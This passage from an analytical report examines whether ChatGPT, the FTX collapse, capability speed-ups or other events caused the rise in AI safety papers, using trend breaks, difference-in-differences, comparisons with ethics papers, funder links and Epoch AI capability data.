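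A monthly count of AI safety preprints would have three full months between ChatGPT and GPT-4, two between GPT-4 and the extinction statement, and five between the statement and Bletchley. That is enough to fit a level and a slope to each gap, since a line needs only two points, but the estimates would be very rough. Responses to these events would also overlap, because a researcher who started a project after ChatGPT might well post the paper after GPT-4. Monthly data could probably distinguish the winter of 2022–2023 from the following autumn, which would be a real improvement. Neither monthly nor daily data could separate the effect of the FTX collapse from that of ChatGPT, because people take months to respond to either.

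To separate the effects of the Future Fund's collapse and ChatGPT's release, an analyst needs series that the two events should affect differently. The Future Fund had made $18.7 million in named grants to AI safety between February and August 2022. Its collapse should have done the most harm to groups that relied on those grants, while ChatGPT should have affected everyone. Comparing papers from those groups with papers from other groups could therefore reveal the effect of the lost money. But the counts would be very small, since the three conferences accepted only 48 safety papers in all of 2022. Grant totals or job advertisements might show the loss sooner and more clearly.

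Each event also happened only once. Alvarez and Ferman (2025) explain in *On the relationship between prediction intervals, tests of sharp nulls and inference* that a single affected case gives little information about outcomes under the event in general. Methods that work with so few cases therefore often rely on strong assumptions about how much the effect varies. For AI safety, even a perfect estimate of ChatGPT's effect would be little help in predicting the effect of the next famous release.

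Pooling events can help only if they are similar. GPT-3 and ChatGPT are both OpenAI language models, so an analyst might average the growth that followed them. In the calendar year after each release, the logarithm of the safety share changed by −0.07 for GPT-3 and 0.46 for ChatGPT, an average of 0.20. In the second year after, it rose by 0.37 and 1.00, an average of 0.69. The average yearly change over the whole series is 0.46, so the analyst might conclude that major releases slow safety research for a year and then speed it up. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3 reached mostly developers and researchers while ChatGPT reached the general public, so the average doesn't describe the growth after either release.

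Smaller events that happen many times are better candidates for pooling. Funders have given first grants for AI safety to many universities at different times, and these grants are more alike than the release of ChatGPT and a government summit are. If five of 20 similar universities receive a grant, there are 15,504 ways to choose the five, so the ranking limit is no longer a problem. The analyst would have to choose universities of similar size or adjust for size, because growth is much more erratic in a department with two safety papers a year than in one with fifty. Such a study could measure how a grant affects a university's output, which would help to estimate how much the lost FTX money mattered.

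## From a break to a cause

Even a clear break shows only that a series changed. To say what changed it, an analyst needs several further premises:

1. The series measures the same thing throughout.
2. Without the event, the series would have followed the baseline.
3. The departure from the baseline is too large to be noise.
4. The departure came after a lag that the analyst stated beforehand.
5. Nothing else that could have caused the departure happened at about the same time.

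If one of these is false, the argument fails, but its conclusion may still be true. ChatGPT could have sped up AI safety research even if no chart can show it.

### Testing the claim about ChatGPT

The safety share measures roughly the same thing in every year, because the compilers applied one definition throughout and relabelling probably explains only a few dozen of the 2024 papers. But researchers disagree a lot about what counts as safety. Silva compared the safety and ethics labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who define safety more broadly. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva's first screening classified only 27% the same way and put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning. This disagreement affects measured growth only if the number of disputed papers grew at a different rate. It probably grew more slowly, since many of them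 concern the robustness of systems older than chatbots.

The baseline premise is much weaker, because the excess over steady growth ranges from two to five times depending on the years fitted. Noise is a less serious problem. The 2024 jump is far larger than counting noise would typically produce, although the formal tests are inconclusive. Nobody seems to have stated a lag beforehand, so the premise that requires one fails.

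Six candidate events fall within twelve months, so the premise that nothing else happened is also false. Some of these events don't compete with ChatGPT as explanations. The pause letter and the Bletchley summit followed a winter in which ChatGPT made AI a public topic. If ChatGPT helped bring about the summit and the summit led to more research, then ChatGPT sped up research indirectly, and a regression that treated the summit as a separate cause would wrongly subtract that part of ChatGPT's effect. The FTX collapse and GPT-4 are competing explanations, because FTX failed for reasons unrelated to chatbots and OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT.

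The claim is easier to assess in two steps, first that ChatGPT drew attention to AI and then that this attention produced research. The evidence for the first step is strong. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that its sample averaged 132 news articles about AI a month before the release and 842 a month after it. The increase came around the end of November 2022, and Google searches followed the same pattern. A sixfold rise within weeks is unlikely to be noise, the effect of another event or the result of choosing a convenient lag. The step from attention to research is doubtful because it takes months or years and overlaps with other events of 2023.

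ChatGPT's effect also depends on what would have happened without it. Other companies were developing similar chatbots, so another one would probably have reached the public within a year or so. In that case ChatGPT only brought the growth forward. The apparent 2.1-fold jump in the safety share equals about 2.2 years of growth at 40% a year. If a rival chatbot would have produced the same jump one year later, ChatGPT greatly raised the share in 2024 but made little difference to it in 2026.

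### When the trend doesn't break

People also make the opposite argument, that an event didn't matter because the trend continued. For example, governance grants in 2023 were close to what their earlier growth predicted, so perhaps ChatGPT made no difference.

This inference also requires that the series measure the same thing throughout, that it run long enough to include a response, and that the test be able to detect an effect of realistic size. The governance series meets none of these conditions because it is missing CSET grants, has only one year of data after the release, and has small early totals.

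Even with perfect data, the inference assumes that the old trend would have continued without the event, and there are three main reasons to doubt that. Growth might have slowed without the event, in which case keeping it on trend was a large effect. The effects of two events might have cancelled out, as those of the FTX collapse and ChatGPT might have for grants. Or the trend might consist entirely of such events.

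Suppose a field starts with 100 papers a year and grows only because of events, such as a new grant programme, a new kind of model or a new conference. One event happens each year and permanently raises output by 40%. After five years the field publishes 538 papers a year. Its growth is a straight line on a log chart, so a search for breaks finds none, even though every event raised output. Without the event in year 3, the field would have published only 384 papers in year 5 and remained 29% smaller in every later year.

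The usual reply is that an explanation that depends on a hidden offset needs evidence for the offset. Otherwise anyone could claim that any event transformed any series, and a flat line would support the claim as well as a jump would. The offset must also be about the right size to hide the event's effect. Suppose an event doubled output and something else cut it by an unknown factor between 1 and 4, with every value equally likely on a log scale. The two would cancel to within 20% of the trend only about 29% of the time. The probability is lower still if there may have been no offset.

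This reply doesn't defeat the objection about FTX. The Future Fund's grants to AI safety and its collapse are well documented, so the offset has a factual basis, though the size of its effect on governance is still unknown. The claim that growth would have slowed in 2023 anyway needs similar support, such as evidence that funders were running out of good applicants or that comparable fields slowed when they reached the same size.

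The many-events objection is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on a coincidence. If fields grow through a steady supply of events, an analyst should expect a straight line. But on this account ChatGPT did only what some event does every year. People who credit it with a boom usually mean it did much more than that, and an unbroken trend is evidence against this stronger claim.

### Comparison series

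A comparison series offers another way to guess what would have happened without an event. It is a series exposed to the same general conditions but not, or less, to the event. The method called difference-in-differences subtracts the comparison series' change from the change in the series of interest. On the log scale, with *E* for the exposed series and *C* for the comparison:

effect = (ln *E*after − ln *E*before) − (ln *C*after − ln *C*before)

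Suppose an event happens just after year 2 and affects only one of two fields.

| Papers | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed field | 50 | 100 | 300 |
| Comparison field | 100 | 200 | 400 |

The exposed field tripled after the event and the comparison field doubled, so the effect is ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.405, or a factor of e^0.405 ≈ 1.5. The exposed field had 300 papers after the event and would have had 200 without it.

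If the analyst uses raw counts instead of logarithms, the effect disappears, because both fields gained 200 papers. The log scale is the right one here because the fields grew in parallel only on that scale before the event. Both doubled between year 0 and year 2, but one gained 50 papers and the other 100. The method assumes that this parallel growth would have continued without the event. This is a weaker form of the baseline premise, since it requires only that growth would have changed equally in both fields, not that it would have stayed constant.

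A poorly chosen comparison gives absurd results. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so an analyst might treat Chinese research as the less exposed series. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* reports that articles on AI safety, broadly defined, grew by 66% in the United States and 365% in China between 2019 and 2024. American output therefore grew to 1.66 times its 2019 level and Chinese output to 4.65 times, and the difference-in-differences estimate would be that ChatGPT cut American safety research by 64%. A far better explanation is that Chinese research was growing faster anyway. Chinese researchers also read about ChatGPT and build chatbots, so they were exposed too.

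### Safety papers and ethics papers

AI ethics is a more promising comparison for AI safety. Researchers in both fields study how AI can harm people, submit to many of the same conferences and can use the same AI writing tools. Silva counted papers in both fields, using "ethics" for work on harms such as discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions.

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
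| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8 times |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | 38 times |

Ethics stayed at 5–7% of all papers. Safety grew about ten times as much as ethics and overtook it in 2025. A general increase in concern about AI therefore can't explain most of the rise in safety papers, unless that concern was mostly about safety.

But safety was already growing faster than ethics before 2024, so their trends were not parallel. The original calculation below allows for that. Silva's range of 5–7% implies about 540 to 750 ethics papers in 2023.

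| | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 | 160 | 1,282 |
| Safety papers per 100 ethics papers | 11 | 21–30 | 106 |
| The same, if the 2020–2023 trend had continued | | | 34–59 |

By 2025 the ratio of safety papers to ethics papers was 1.8 to 3.1 times what the earlier trend predicted. The steady-growth baselines gave a similar excess for the safety share at the three conferences. This is fairly good evidence that something specific to safety changed after 2023, though the earlier trend starts from only 34 papers and may already include some of ChatGPT's effect in 2023.

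Ethics researchers were exposed to ChatGPT too. Among the ethics and safety papers that Silva identified as focused on race, the number studying language models or other generative models rose from about 1 in 2020 to 37 in 2025. The comparison therefore measures only how much more ChatGPT affected safety than ethics. If ChatGPT raised both, the comparison understates its effect on safety.

Papers that move from one field to the other cause the opposite error. Under Silva's rules, research on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it mainly treats bias as a safety problem, for example by testing whether a chatbot is harmless. If 100 of the safety papers in 2025 would have been ethics papers under the habits of 2020, the true figure would be 90 safety papers per 100 ethics papers instead of 106. That would reduce the excess, but most of it would remain.

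The comparison also can't separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of other causes that affect safety more than ethics. These include the Bletchley summit, grants for safety research and the arrival of models capable enough to raise safety questions.

### Papers with and without a link to the safety field

If money from dedicated safety funders drove the growth, papers linked to those funders and to safety organisations should have grown fastest. The conference table's compilers searched the first pages and acknowledgements of the safety papers for the names of listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The original calculations below use their figures for 2019 and for the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text they could retrieve.

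| Safety papers | 2019 | 2026 | Growth | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to a tracked organisation or funder | 5 | 150 | 30 times | 63% |
| No link found | 4 | 804 | 201 times | 113% |
| Total | 9 | 954 | 106 times | 95% |

Papers with no link found grew almost seven times as much. They account for 800 of the 945 additional papers, or 85%.

The result holds even though the 2019 figures are small. If three of the nine papers that year had been linked instead of five, linked papers would still have grown more slowly than the rest, 50-fold against 134-fold. If the true linked share in 2019 had been 16%, as in 2026, a sample of nine would contain five or more linked papers less than 1% of the time.

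The compilers call their count of linked papers a lower bound because their search can miss a credit deep in an appendix, and they estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting the 2026 total for this gives 167 linked papers, which is still only 33-fold growth. If linked papers had grown as fast as papers overall, 530 of the 954 would be linked, and the search would have missed more than two thirds of those 530.

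The linked share may not have fallen smoothly between 2019 and 2026. The compilers found about 600 linked papers over all eight years. Subtracting those from 2019 and 2026 leaves about 445 for 2020 to 2025, or a third of the 1,320 safety papers accepted in those years. In 2026 the linked share was 16%, about half that. Outsiders may have arrived in large numbers in a single year, the search may have worked less well on the 2026 papers, or the two totals may use slightly different definitions of a link.

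Organisations may also do safety research that they don't publish. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted generative AI papers from five large AI companies and six American universities. They found some evidence that public output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They also cite reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. If so, the linked count understates the growth of safety work inside companies, but this doesn't change where the growth in published papers came from.

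Dedicated safety funding therefore can't directly explain most of the rise. Only 120 papers, about 5% of the total, credit Open Philanthropy, by far the largest funder in the acknowledgements. Grants may still have contributed indirectly by paying for early papers, datasets and courses that drew in people who never applied for a grant. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that money and research attention rarely rise together and that one tends to follow the other by years, so a grant in 2019 could plausibly have contributed to unfunded papers in 2024.

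The growth from outside fits better with AI progress as the cause. A university researcher can study how to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers without a safety grant or a job at a safety organisation, and by 2024 there were many chatbots to study. The growth also fits with ChatGPT as the cause, and with some relabelling of ordinary machine-learning research. Yearly figures for the linked and unlinked groups would help separate these explanations by showing whether the groups diverged before or after ChatGPT.

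### AI progress as the cause

If AI progress drove the growth, an analyst might expect measures of progress to speed up shortly before safety research did. *AI Safety for Everyone* doesn't test its assumption that deep learning caused part of the growth since 2016, and its search makes the assumption hard to test. The review looked for papers that mention AI or machine learning together with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". As machine learning grew, this search would have found more papers every year even if researchers' interest in safety had stayed the same. The largest group of the 383 papers the review kept dealt with noisy data and outliers, which concern almost anyone who trains a model. Dividing each year's count by the number of machine-learning papers published that year would be a simple first check.

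Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, provides a direct measure for more recent years. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many standard tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for a break in the best score achieved to date. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, the analysis kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. The best fit put it at 8 April 2024, when progress sped up from about 8 to 15 points a year.

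That is too late to have caused the jump in safety papers. Authors had already submitted their papers for ICLR 2024 and ICML 2024, and the deadline for NeurIPS 2024 came about six weeks later. The number of safety papers on arXiv had more than doubled in 2023.

The date of the break is very uncertain, however. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 17 March 2023, three days after the release of GPT-4, to 19 August 2024. The early end is before most of the rise in safety papers and the late end is after the NeurIPS 2024 deadline, so the data don't show whether the break came before or after that rise.

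Whether there was a single break is also uncertain. BIC favours the broken line by 3.4 points, the same margin by which it favoured a break in the safety share. Epoch AI resampled the record-setting models 2,000 times, and the broken line won on BIC in about 80% of the samples. The resampling shows that the result is fairly stable, but not how often the same search would find a break in a series without one. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) nevertheless calls the break "statistically significant" and uses it as evidence that AI develops through long periods of stasis and sudden leaps. The period before the break was not one of stasis, because scores were rising by 8 points a year.

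Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more demanding method, fitting eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of progress and comparing how well they predicted later data. Three measures sped up: a combined score on mathematics tests, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, and the index. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems with few attempts allowed, followed a single straight line. The best model for the three that sped up used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves, which have no break date, did nearly as well. The evidence for a speed-up also comes mostly from coding and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

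Epoch AI later used data up to September 2026 to estimate progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, even longer after the number of safety papers began to rise.

The cause of the speed-up is disputed. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the faster trend seems to start in February or March 2024, months before the first reasoning model, and that several non-reasoning models lie on it.

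AI progress could still have driven the growth in safety research even if it had no break of its own. A steady rise in one series can cause a sudden rise in another if the response starts at a threshold. Language models may have improved at a constant rate until, around 2022 or 2023, they became useful enough that millions of people used them and researchers found them worth testing. The date of a capability break would then be irrelevant. But an analyst can make this explanation fit by placing the threshold wherever the safety papers start to rise. Testing it would require defining the threshold without looking at those papers, for example as a score on a particular benchmark.

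Another test is to compare topics within safety research, because some depend on language models much more than others. Silva gives each topic's share by year, and this report's calculations below convert those shares into approximate numbers of papers.

| Topic | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking, testing and constraining models | 6 | 770 | about 130 times |
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 | 417 | 22 times |
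| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) | 6 | 8 | 1.3 times |

The topic that needs a capable model to work on grew about a hundred times as much as the one that needs only mathematics. The 2020 counts are very small, but a few misclassified papers are unlikely to explain a difference this large. This suggests that language models, rather than a general rise in concern about AI, caused most of the growth. General concern should also have drawn some new people to theory, unless they found it too difficult or conferences wouldn't accept their papers.

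The contrast doesn't show that ChatGPT in particular was responsible. Researchers could study GPT-3 from 2020 and download other companies' models from 2023, and many would have wanted to test these models even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The case for ChatGPT as the cause would be considerably stronger if a count showed that most safety papers from 2023 and 2024 tested it or models built to imitate it.
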